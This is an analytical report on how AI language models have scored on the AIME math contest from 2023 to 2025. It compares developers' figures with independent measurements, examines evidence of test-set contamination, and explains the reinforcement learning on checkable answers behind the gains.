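| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 44.6% (6.7) | OpenAI | – | Above the median |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 74% (11.1) | OpenAI | 81.7% (12.3) | Top 13% |
| o3, preview only | Dec 2024 | 96.7% (14.5), probably a vote | OpenAI | – | Top 1% |
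| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 78.7% (11.8) | Microsoft | 70.0% (10.5) | Top 13% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Jan 2025 | 87.3% (13.1) | OpenAI | 86.7% (13.0) | Top 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 55.3% (8.3) | Microsoft | 49.2% (7.4) | Above the median |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 92% (13.8) | Probably Google | 87.5% (13.1) | Top 1% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 95.2% (14.3), with tools | OpenAI | 89.2% (13.4) | Top 1% |
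| o4-mini, high effort | Apr 2025 | 98.7% (14.8), with tools | OpenAI | 91.7% (13.8) | Top 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | – | – | 69.2% (10.4) | Top 13% |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | – | – | 90.8% (13.6) | Top 1% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | – | – | 95.0% (14.3) | Top 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | – | – | 84.2% (12.6) | Top 13%, just under the top-1% line |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | – | – | 95.0% (14.3), Google's figure | Top 1% |
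| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | – | – | 100% (15), OpenAI's figure | Top 1% |

### One or two problems in thirty

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that gave its scores on the AMC 10 and AMC 12, the two contests that lead to the AIME. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, the average score from random guessing, and 60 on the AMC 12, which OpenAI placed between the 45th and 66th percentile of entrants. The MAA invites roughly the top 13 to 15% on the AMC 12, so a student with those scores would not have qualified for the AIME.

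The oldest model in the table is the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Its score comes from *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (June 2024), which introduced a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared it with several competitors on AIME 2024. Students took that exam after GPT-4 Turbo's release, so this version cannot have seen the problems in training.

DeepSeek used greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most probable next piece of text, so each model had one fixed answer per problem. The November version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 1 of the 30 problems, and the April version solved 3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o solved 2 each, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 in the test solved 1. DeepSeek's own model solved 4, or 5 when a vote among 64 attempts chose each answer.

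The order within this group means very little. One right answer in 30 is compatible with a true success rate from well under 1% to about 17%, and three right answers with a rate from 2% to 27%. Pooling the five tests of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models gives a steadier figure of 10 right answers out of 150, or 6.7%. That is equivalent to one point out of 15, compared with 5 for the median student.

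Later results are consistent with this. GPT-4o solved about one problem in ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got 4 of 120 answers right in MathArena's runs.

All of these models were already good at easier mathematics. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o solved 95.8% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 76.6% of MATH, a large collection of contest problems mostly easier than the AIME's. Like the AIME, MATH asks for a final answer and gives no options, so the drop from 76.6% to 2 problems in 30 on the AIME must come mainly from the difficulty of the problems.

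The 2024 exams weren't unusually hard for machines either. *SBSC* (2025), a paper on solving contest problems by writing code in steps, tests DeepSeekCoder 2.5, a successor to DeepSeek's earlier model, on the last 11 years of AIME problems. With written working and one attempt per problem, the model scored 8.48%, even though most of the problems had been on the internet for years. The reported percentages fit a set of 330 problems, which would mean the model solved 28. With that many problems, the 95% interval is about ±3 points, much narrower than a 30-problem test allows. A vote among seven attempts raised the score to 10.3%, and several methods that let the model run code raised it to between 19% and 24%.

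### Specialists, then o1

By mid-2024 the best models at contest problems were no longer general-purpose ones but specialists that companies had tuned on large amounts of mathematics. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) compares several of these specialists on AIME 2024. A mathematics version of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 7 problems, while the ordinary version solved 2. Alibaba's largest model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, solved 9, which is worth 4.5 points, half a point below the median student. It has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The smallest version has 1.5 billion and solved 3 problems, as many as GPT-4 Turbo did at its best.

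Tuning on mathematics did not by itself guarantee a high score. NuminaMath, another mathematics model with 72 billion parameters, solved 1 problem with a single attempt at each and 3 with a vote among 64 attempts.

Qwen2.5-Math's score of 9 out of 30 is also imprecise, with an interval of about ±16 percentage points, so the model could have been well below the median student or somewhat above. Alibaba reported that a vote among 64 attempts left the score at 9, while a trained scorer that picked one answer from the same number of attempts raised it to 13. The model apparently found some right answers too rarely for them to win a vote. A score of 13 is 43.3%, about what o1-preview scored with a single attempt.

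OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. With one attempt per problem, o1-preview scored the equivalent of 6.7 points, above that year's median of 5 and the mean of either paper. The full o1 scored 11.1, in a range that about one student in eight reaches. GPT-4o, released four months earlier, scored 1.4. OpenAI also reported higher scores for o1 when it used voting or reranking across multiple attempts.

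OpenAI published the o1 scores about three months before it released the full model, but customers apparently got the system it had tested. Microsoft ran o1 for its *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) and measured 74.6% on AIME 2024, compared with OpenAI's 74.4%. MathArena measured o1 at 81.7% with medium thinking effort on AIME 2025, which students first saw two months after o1 came out.

### The two versions of o3

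On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 and gave its AIME 2024 score as 96.7%, or 29 of the 30 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* (2024) also reported that it missed one question. The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 scored slightly lower on AIME 2024, with 95.2% even with access to tools, according to a chart OpenAI later published with its open gpt-oss models. Its score without tools was presumably lower still, because tools raised its AIME 2025 score by about 9 points.

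Some of the difference probably comes from how the scores were calculated. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Introduces o3*, written on the day of the preview, compares o3's 96.7% with 83.3% for o1 and 56.7% for o1-preview. The o1 and o1-preview scores come from votes among 64 attempts, and their single-attempt scores were 74.4% and 44.6%.

This doesn't prove that o3's score was also a vote, since OpenAI compared a single-attempt score with older voted ones when it launched o3-mini a month later. But the score itself also suggests a vote. A vote produces one answer per problem, so a voted score on 30 problems is normally a whole number of thirtieths. The 83.3% for o1 is 25 problems, the 56.7% for o1-preview is 17, and the 96.7% for o3 is 29. Averages over many single attempts usually fall between thirtieths, as 74.4% and 44.6% do.

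OpenAI certainly used many attempts per question elsewhere in the same presentation. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter analysis from that day, reports that o3's competitive programming rating came from a vote among an undisclosed number of attempts. It also notes that many readers overlook the shading in OpenAI's bar charts, where the solid part of a bar shows the single-attempt score and the shaded part shows the result of the vote.

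Voting alone could account for the whole gap. If the preview solved about 89% of problems in single attempts, as the released o3 did on AIME 2025, it would average just under 27 out of 30, and voting would need to add two or three problems to reach 29. Voting raised o1's score by 2.7 problems, from 22.3 to 25.

But the two o3s were also different systems. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested both and asked OpenAI what had changed. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the list of differences includes these:

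- The released o3 is a different model from the one that ARC Prize tested in December.
- The preview could use more computing per answer than OpenAI makes available in the product.
- OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and product use, and it accepts images as well as text.

The preview had scored 76% on the first version of the puzzles with its lower computing budget and 88% with the higher one. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for ARC Prize to report a score.

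The drop on the puzzles is larger than one would expect on the AIME. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but did not train the released model directly on the puzzles. For mathematics, the computing budget matters more than this difference in training. At the higher setting, the preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Interconnects calculated that each attempt used about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to some 57 million tokens per puzzle, far more than a company could use to answer an ordinary customer's question. OpenAI did not say whether it used a similar budget for the AIME.

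The preview's higher score most likely came from a vote among many attempts, and the next most likely reason is a larger computing budget. A difference in underlying ability is possible but not needed to explain the scores. Customers never had access to the preview, and its 96.7% is best read as a demonstration result.

### From o3-mini to GPT-5

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. MathArena measured its score on AIME 2025 at 70.0%, or 10.5 points, which puts it among the top 13% of students. Microsoft measured a higher score, 78.7%, on AIME 2024, although students found the 2024 papers harder. An unexpectedly high score on an older exam is a common sign of contamination.

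OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of the same month, days before students sat the first 2025 paper, so the 2025 problems were not yet public. At high thinking effort, it scored 86.7% on them in MathArena's runs, equivalent to 13.0 points. That is above the top-1% line, though the interval of ±6.1 percentage points extends below it.

The effort setting matters as much here as the choice of model. o3-mini scored 48.3% (7.2 points) at low effort, a little better than the median student, and 76.7% (11.5 points) at medium effort. Its successor, o4-mini, scored 61.7%, 84.2% and 91.7% at low, medium and high effort. Comparing o3-mini with the students is therefore incomplete without the effort setting.

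o3-mini also has two AIME 2024 scores from its own maker. On OpenAI's launch page the high-effort score was 83.6%, while the later chart with the gpt-oss models has 87.3%. Microsoft measured 88.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs. A gap of 3.7 points is about one problem in 30, well within that scatter, so it doesn't need a special explanation.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April. All three scored above the top-1% line on AIME 2025, although by then the problems had been public for weeks. The smaller o4-mini scored slightly higher than o3 in MathArena's runs, and OpenAI called it the best-performing benchmarked model on AIME 2024 and 2025.

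Companies often keep a model's name when they replace the model. The May 6 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3% on AIME 2025, and the version listed without a date scored 87.5%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 89.2% after its May 28 update, 19 points more than the January version, and moved from the top 13% of students to the top 1%. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, went from 25.0% to 50.0% with its March 24 update.

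xAI's Grok 4 scored 90.8% in July 2025 and GPT-5 scored 95.0% in August. By then the top of the table was crowded with models that anyone could download. GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 93.3%, a Qwen3 model from July scored 92.5%, and the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 89.2% at a cost of $0.22 per contest. With 30 problems, the differences between these and GPT-5 are mostly too small to mean anything.

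The full AIME 2025 results of Balunovic and colleagues have 51 entries, with some models listed more than once at different effort settings. Sixteen entries are above the top-1% line, and 43 are above the median student's 40%. Six of the eight entries below the median are models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The other two are an early preview of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ and a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's output.

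Anthropic's models were the exception among those of the big American companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.2% with extended thinking, a month after o3-mini reached 86.7%. Claude Opus 4 scored 69.2% in MathArena's runs, slightly less than R1, which was released four months earlier, and cost an average of $34.26 per contest, compared with $0.72 for R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, came within a quarter of a point of the top-1% line.

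### Developers' figures beside independent ones

Developers choose their own test conditions and have an interest in the result. For AIME 2025, several of their figures can be compared with MathArena's, and some with Microsoft's as well. All the figures below are for single attempts without tools, except Anthropic's second one.

| Model | Developer's own figure | MathArena | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
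| o1 | – | 81.7% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.5% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 49.2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 87.5% | – |
| o3 | 88.9% | 89.2% | – |
| o4-mini, high effort | 92.7% | 91.7% | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 74.2% | (developer) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.5%, or 90.0% with selection among attempts | 69.2% | – |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 95.0% | – |

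OpenAI's 86.5% for o3-mini comes from the gpt-oss chart, which is labeled as showing models with tools. But o3-mini is starred there, which probably means it had none, since its score is almost identical to MathArena's without tools. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figure comes from Microsoft's table but is almost certainly Google's, because Microsoft printed a standard deviation beside the results it produced itself, and Gemini's AIME scores have none.

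The table shows no sign that OpenAI or Google overstated their models' scores. MathArena's score was higher than the developer's for four of the five models, and the largest difference, one point for o4-mini, is less than a third of a problem. Microsoft's figure for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is 3.8 points above MathArena's, but both measurements have error margins wider than that.

Anthropic gave two scores for Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, 90.0% and 75.5%. The higher score is almost 21 points above MathArena's 69.2%, but it came from a high-compute setup that made several attempts in parallel and used a scoring model to choose among them, much as OpenAI had done to get 93% for o1. The 75.5% is the comparable score. It is 6.3 points above MathArena's result, or about two problems in 30, and falls within MathArena's interval of ±8.3 points. Some of the remaining difference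 may come from how much the model was allowed to write before answering, but chance alone could explain it.

The most puzzling gap is between two testers that did not develop o1. MathArena's and Microsoft's scores for the model on AIME 2025 differ by more than 10 points, or about three problems. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Microsoft's runs had a standard deviation of 5.7 points and an average over several runs varies less than that. Marking is also an unlikely cause, since the two testers' scores for R1 are within half a point of each other. Thinking effort is a more likely one. MathArena ran o1 at medium effort, and if Microsoft used a lower setting, a 10-point drop would be unsurprising, since o3-mini lost 28 points between medium and low. Both scores place o1 in the top 13% of students but below the top-1% line.

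In every case here where the scoring scheme and settings were the same, the developer's score and the independent score were close. Independent tests are therefore most useful for finding out what a developer's score means.

### The perfect scores of late 2025

Google announced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a score of 95.0% on AIME 2025 without tools and 100% when the model could run code. In December OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 with 100% without tools. Both companies measured their own models. There is little reason to doubt that they reported the scores accurately, since earlier developer figures had matched MathArena's well, but the problems had been online since February.

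The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero for a score of 100%, which can't be right. A better method is to find the lowest success rate that could plausibly produce a perfect score. A model that solves each problem with probability p gets N answers in a row right with probability pᴺ. If p is 90.5% and N is 30, this comes to 5%, so a perfect score on one run through the 30 problems is compatible with a true success rate of only about 90%. With four runs, or 120 answers, this lower limit rises to 97.5%.

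The same calculation applies to the comparison with GPT-5, which got 114 of 120 answers right. A model with an average success rate of 95% would solve all 30 problems in a single run at most 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and that often only if it were equally likely to fail each problem. If there were one problem it could never solve, it would never get a perfect score. A single perfect run by GPT-5.2 would therefore be fairly weak evidence of an improvement on GPT-5, while four perfect runs would be strong evidence. In either case, the improvement on this exam would be about one and a half problems out of 30.

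Models could now solve most problems of this level at least some of the time. Epoch AI sorted contest problems by a difficulty rating from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, to find the level at which models still failed. Only four AIME problems were available at one of the ratings, so Epoch added the harder half of HMMT, 15 problems rated 5.5 to 6. GPT-5 scored 78% on these and solved all but one at least once, and other models solved the remaining one. At difficulty 7, models had solved each of the five problems in MathArena's tests at least once, though not every time.

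A model that can solve each problem some of the time only has to become more reliable to score 100%. Extra attempts can provide some of that reliability, as they did for o4-mini with Python.

Perfect scores are very rare among students. Fewer than one in a thousand got one on the 2010 AIME I. For a model, a perfect score can mean solving all 30 problems from a year's two papers, but a student is allowed to take only one of those papers.

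Once models score 100%, the exam is no longer useful for ranking them, though they may be far apart in ability. Harder contests had already separated models with similar AIME scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both scored 87.5% on AIME 2025, but 58.1% and 83.1% respectively on CMIMC, a student tournament run at Carnegie Mellon University. Balunovic and colleagues expected that models could saturate final-answer contests as early as 2026.

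## Whether the models had seen the problems

A model's AIME score measures mathematical skill only if the model had to work out the answers. Contamination, the presence of test problems or near copies of them in a model's training or tuning data, can raise a score without any gain in skill. The AIME is especially vulnerable to contamination because its problems and solutions go online soon after students take the exam and stay there.

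### How exam problems get into a model

Language models learn mostly from web text. Art of Problem Solving publishes the AIME problems with solutions, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large sample of the web, collects some of those pages. A model trained on such a page may be able to repeat the answer, but exposure doesn't guarantee it, as DeepSeekCoder 2.5's low score on old AIME problems shows.

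Training sets built from past contests probably have a stronger effect. Past AIME problems suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check the answers. The DAPO training set, a public collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, contains most of the 2022 and 2023 exams. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) started with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and removed every problem that overlapped with its training or validation data. This removed 28 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 26 of the 30 from 2023, but none from 2024 or 2025. A model trained on the DAPO set and then tested on AIME 2023 would have seen most of the problems in training.

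A developer can also contaminate a score without training on any AIME problems, by using the exam to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company trains ten versions, and each would solve 80% of AIME problems in the long run. On any particular 30 problems, some versions will do better than 80% by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 90% on average, and the company will release that version. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the gain is smaller. The gain applies only to those 30 problems and disappears on the next exam.

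### Copying an answer and knowing a similar problem

A model shows no mathematical skill when it repeats a memorised answer, but recognising a familiar type of problem is what a well-prepared student does. Many cases fall between these two.

Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for online versions of the AIME 2025 problems. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems on sites such as Quora and Mathematics Stack Exchange. The similarity varies a lot. Problem 1 of AIME I, about number bases, had already appeared on Quora in almost the same form. Problem 6 of AIME I gives the area of an isosceles trapezoid and the radius of its inscribed circle. The online version has the same figure but different numbers.

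Problem 2 of AIME II shows why the difference matters. It asks for the sum of all positive integers n such that n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). Substituting n = −2 into the product gives a remainder of 3 × 1 × 13 = 39, so n + 2 must divide 39. The solutions are n = 1, 11 and 37, and their sum is 49. The online question asks when n + 3 divides n² + 27. Substituting n = −3 gives 36, so n + 3 must divide 36. A model that copied the online answer would get the AIME problem wrong, while one that had learned the substitution would solve both.

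Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the eight problems did not affect the overall results, because most of them were easy. The problems' positions on the exams support this, since six were among the first seven and the other two were both number 10 of 15.

A worst case gives a rough upper limit on the effect. o3-mini at high effort got 104 of 120 answers right on AIME 2025, or 86.7%. If it got all eight of these problems right in every run, and only because it had seen them, its score on the other 22 would still be 72 out of 88, or 81.8%. The same calculation lowers o1's score from 81.7% to 75.0%. The other 22 problems include the ten hardest, numbers 11 to 15 on each exam.

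### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

A model that had seen the 2024 problems should do better on AIME 2024 than on a new exam of the same difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues tested this by plotting each model's AIME 2025 score on the horizontal axis and its AIME 2024 score on the vertical axis. They added a line through the pairs of scores that put a student at the same rank in each year. A model on the line did equally well in both years compared with students, while a model above it did better on AIME 2024 than its 2025 score would predict.

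Most models were 10 to 20 percentage points above the line, but QwQ-32B-Preview, the early version of Alibaba's reasoning model, was nearly 60 points above it. It solved only 33.3% of the 2025 problems, so a margin that large would put its 2024 score in the high 80s, about level with o3-mini. No plausible difference between the exams could explain such a gap, and Balunovic and colleagues called it extreme contamination.

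The same comparison on HMMT, the harder student tournament, showed much smaller gaps. The paper's explanation is that HMMT is less well known and so less likely to be in training sets. HMMT is a useful control because if models generally did worse on newer contests, the same pattern would have appeared there.

The 2025 exam was easier than the 2024 exam, so the comparison needs a correction based on student scores. The median qualifier scored 5 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, so a model with no contamination should have scored a little higher on the 2025 papers. Equal scores in both years are therefore slight evidence of contamination. Microsoft tested four models on both exams, which allows a rough check. The mean student score rose by about 3.5 percentage points between the two years, and the last column adds that to each model's gap.

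| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 points | 9.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 8.3 points | 11.8 points |
| o1 | 74.6% | 71.4% | 3.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.3% | 53% | 2.3 points | 5.8 points |

All four gaps are in the same direction as MathArena's but smaller. Adding the same average to every model's score is cruder than matching ranks, especially near the top of the scale, where there are very few students to compare with.

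If more students had seen leaked 2025 problems in advance, the exam would look easier than it was, and the line would exaggerate the contamination of AIME 2024. The correction also assumes that problems that are easier for students are easier for models. Across the four contests that MathArena ran, models averaged 64.5% on algebra and 48.8% on combinatorics (counting problems), so they would score higher in a year with more algebra. But replacing three combinatorics problems out of 30 with algebra problems would raise the average score by only about 1.6 percentage points.

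The most serious weakness is that every model was tested on the same 60 problems. If the 2025 papers happened to contain a few problems that are especially hard for language models, nearly all the scores would shift in the same direction, so the dozens of models above the line are not dozens of independent pieces of evidence. The comparison is strong evidence against QwQ-32B-Preview and moderate evidence against the rest.

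The size of the margin matters most for models with scores only on AIME 2024. o1-preview scored 44.6%, or 6.7 out of 15. If contamination added 10 to 20 percentage points, its real score would have been between 3.7 and 5.2, which is at or below the median qualifier's score instead of above it.

### Traces of AIME 2024

There is also direct evidence that the 2024 problems were in the kind of text that developers use to train models. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that can search 46 terabytes of web text for exact matches. They cut each test problem into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted how many appeared in the text. They called a problem "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared, and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% did.

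| Collection of text | Date of the newest text | Suspicious AIME 2024 problems | Dirty AIME 2024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DCLM-baseline | 2022 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Common Crawl, January 2025 | January 2025 | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The first two collections are older than the exam, so their suspicious problems must be false alarms, probably from stock phrases that AIME problems share. In the January 2025 crawl, 10% of the problems were dirty and another 43% suspicious, far more than false alarms can explain. Xu and colleagues traced one of the dirty problems to the Art of Problem Solving website, where the answer appears with the problem.

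The search found only one dirty problem in the next crawl. The others may still have been on the web, because each crawl covers a different sample of pages. The 10% figure is probably too low, since the search missed any page where a formula was written slightly differently. But a problem in a crawl may not be in a model's training data. Developers filter these crawls, and OpenAI had released o1 before Common Crawl made this one.

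In *PHYBench*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2024 for comparison with their own physics test. The model averaged above 99% over 16 runs, so at most 4 of its 480 answers were wrong. Because the score was so high, they suspected that the model had memorised some of the problems.

Google's own figures make the suspicion much stronger. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.0% on AIME 2025, close to the 70.8% that MathArena measured. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and 92% on AIME 2024 in Google's tests. Flash therefore beat Pro on the 2024 exam but scored 16 points lower on the 2025 one. Lenient marking is an unlikely explanation, because Qiu and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 at 79.8% on AIME 2024, close to Microsoft's 78.7%. Qiu and colleagues may have used a different version of Flash than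 Google did, but a 27-point difference between versions would be very large.

This result still can't distinguish memorised answers from heavy practice on the same problems. If Google had used AIME 2024 for reinforcement learning, the model could have learned to work through each of those 30 problems reliably without memorising the answers. In either case, its score would not show how well it handles new problems.

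### Models that came out before the exam

The best evidence against contamination as the main explanation for high scores comes from models released before the contests. Students took AIME I on February 6, 2025 and AIME II on February 12, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. MathArena tested models within hours or days of each contest. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o scored 11.7%, DeepSeek-R1 70.0%, o1 81.7% and o3-mini 86.7%, and all four came out before February 6.

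The best score rose by 75 points between GPT-4o and o3-mini on problems that OpenAI could not have trained either model on before release. Contamination may have inflated some models' AIME 2024 scores by 10 or 20 points, but it cannot account for this rise on a new exam. Balunovic and colleagues report strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, but they also say their February tests showed that reasoning models' performance on older contests carried over well to new ones.

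One objection is that a model's release date doesn't settle what it had seen. *ScienceArena* (2026), which compares models on science Olympiads, warns that this applies to its own results. Outsiders use a closed model through the company's servers and can't check which version is answering, so the company could in theory update the model after an exam. Balunovic and colleagues consider this possible but very unlikely, because developers need far longer than a few days to add new data to a model.

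The objection does not apply to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released the model's weights in January 2025, and the copies people downloaded then could not be changed to include February's problems. Only an early leak or the similar problems online could have inflated R1's score. o1 and o3-mini scored higher, but accepting their scores means trusting that OpenAI did not change the models that week, though there is no sign that it changed them.

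### A drop from unfinished reasoning

A model may score lower on new problems for reasons other than having memorised the answers to old ones. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It solved 58.5% of 200 sampled AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but 36.7% (11 of 30) of the AIME 2025 problems. They give the model's training cutoff as July 2024, so the 2025 problems were new to it.

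They then separated the answers by whether the model had finished its chain of thought. They stopped each attempt at 10,000 tokens, and many attempts were still going then, often in a repetitive loop.

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when finished | 90.3% | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 6.6% | 0% (0 of 19) |
| Overall accuracy | 58.5% | 36.7% |

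The whole drop comes from the first row. If the model had kept its older accuracy in both groups but finished only 36.7% of its attempts, it would have scored about 37%, almost exactly its actual score. Oladri and colleagues conclude that the 2025 problems were harder or less familiar for the model and that memorisation was not the main reason for its older scores.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion, because memorisation could itself help a model finish. A model that half remembers a solution will take the right path early and stop when it reaches the answer, while on an unfamiliar problem it may wander until it runs out of space. Contamination would then show up in this table as a higher share of finished attempts on old problems. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need old problems that the model had never seen, which are hard to find because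 40 years of exams are online.

Oladri and colleagues report one possible sign of memory. On old problems, 5 of the model's 76 unfinished attempts (6.6%) had the correct answer. They suggest that the model partly remembered some of the answers, since the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, where none of the 19 unfinished attempts was correct. However, at a 6.6% rate, there would be about a 27% chance of getting 0 out of 19. In an earlier run on the same old problems, the correct unfinished answers came only from the easier ones, with 18.2% accuracy on problems 1 to 5 and none right on problems 11 to 15. Memorised answers should be about as common for hard problems as for easy ones, so it is more likely that the model had already found the answer to an easy problem and kept writing.

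The experiment also covers only one small model, run with greedy decoding, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. The experiment shows that a 22-point drop between old and new problems can have a cause other than lost answers, but not what caused the smaller drops in o3-mini or R1.

### AIME 2026 as a fresh test

Newer models may have seen the AIME 2025 problems too. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of thinking effort, reports that Anthropic's Sonnet model at low effort answered two of them correctly in about 10 tokens each, barely enough to write the answer and too few for any hidden working. On the problems at the same positions in AIME 2026, held in February 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Problems at the same position can differ in difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that the model recalled the 2025 answers.

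The perfect AIME 2025 scores of late 2025 deserve less weight than o3-mini's 86.7%. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten months after the exam, so the problems had time to reach its training data. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had memorised them. A model as strong as GPT-5 would solve most of them anyway, but a few remembered answers would be enough to raise a score from 95% to 100%.

AIME 2026 can also be used to check MathArena's comparison between 2024 and 2025. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested three of Alibaba's open models on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. Alibaba had released all three models by early August 2025, well before the 2026 exam. The last row gives the mean student score for each year as a percentage.

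| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.5% | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 75.0% | 60.6% | 75.1% |
| Mean student score | 37.8% | 41.3% | 42.7% |

Both Qwen3 models scored 13 or 14 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and the correction for students widens the gap to between 16 and 18 points, within MathArena's range for most models. Those two exams alone would make both models look contaminated, but the larger one scored 75.1% on AIME 2026, which it could not have seen, and the smaller one recovered most of its loss. Both models did worst on AIME 2025, although it had been public for more than five months when Alibaba released them.

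Most likely, the AIME 2025 problems were unusually hard for these models but not for students. If that was also true of other models, MathArena's comparison overstates the contamination of AIME 2024. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2026 instead, with the same correction for students, reduces the excess to about 5 points for the larger Qwen3 model and 10 for the smaller. The larger model still scored lowest on AIME 2025 after Zhang and colleagues trained it further with their own method. It scored 81.8% on AIME 2024, 74.1% on AIME 2025 and 79.7% on AIME 2026.

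The scores of the oldest model, Qwen2.5-7B, fit the contamination explanation better. Its score halved after 2024 and stayed at that level, as expected if its training data had included some of the 2024 problems and none of the later ones. But the score fell from about three problems to fewer than two, so one lucky answer in 2024 could account for most of the drop.

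## What raised the scores

The gap between GPT-4o's 11.7% on AIME 2025 and o3-mini's 86.7% comes mostly from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and from the much longer reasoning that models write after this training. Better base models also helped, partly because reinforcement learning works better on them.

### Rewarding right answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been tuned to answer questions. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, often written by people.

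Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no written solutions, only problems and their final answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek did it. One training step works like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 512 attempts in all.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A separate reward covers the format of the response.
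3. The procedure compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the text of the others less probable.

A right attempt changes the model much more when few other attempts at the same problem are right. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right and all 16 have the correct format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage of a right attempt would be +3.87 if it were the only one, and +0.26 if 15 were right.

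If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about that problem from that step. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

AIME problems suit this method well. Each has one whole-number answer, so a program can mark millions of attempts without a human judge. A random guess earns a reward only once in a thousand tries, compared with once in four to eight on the multiple-choice science questions that DeepSeek also used. Problems are also plentiful, since the MAA had published 945 for the AIME alone by the end of 2022.

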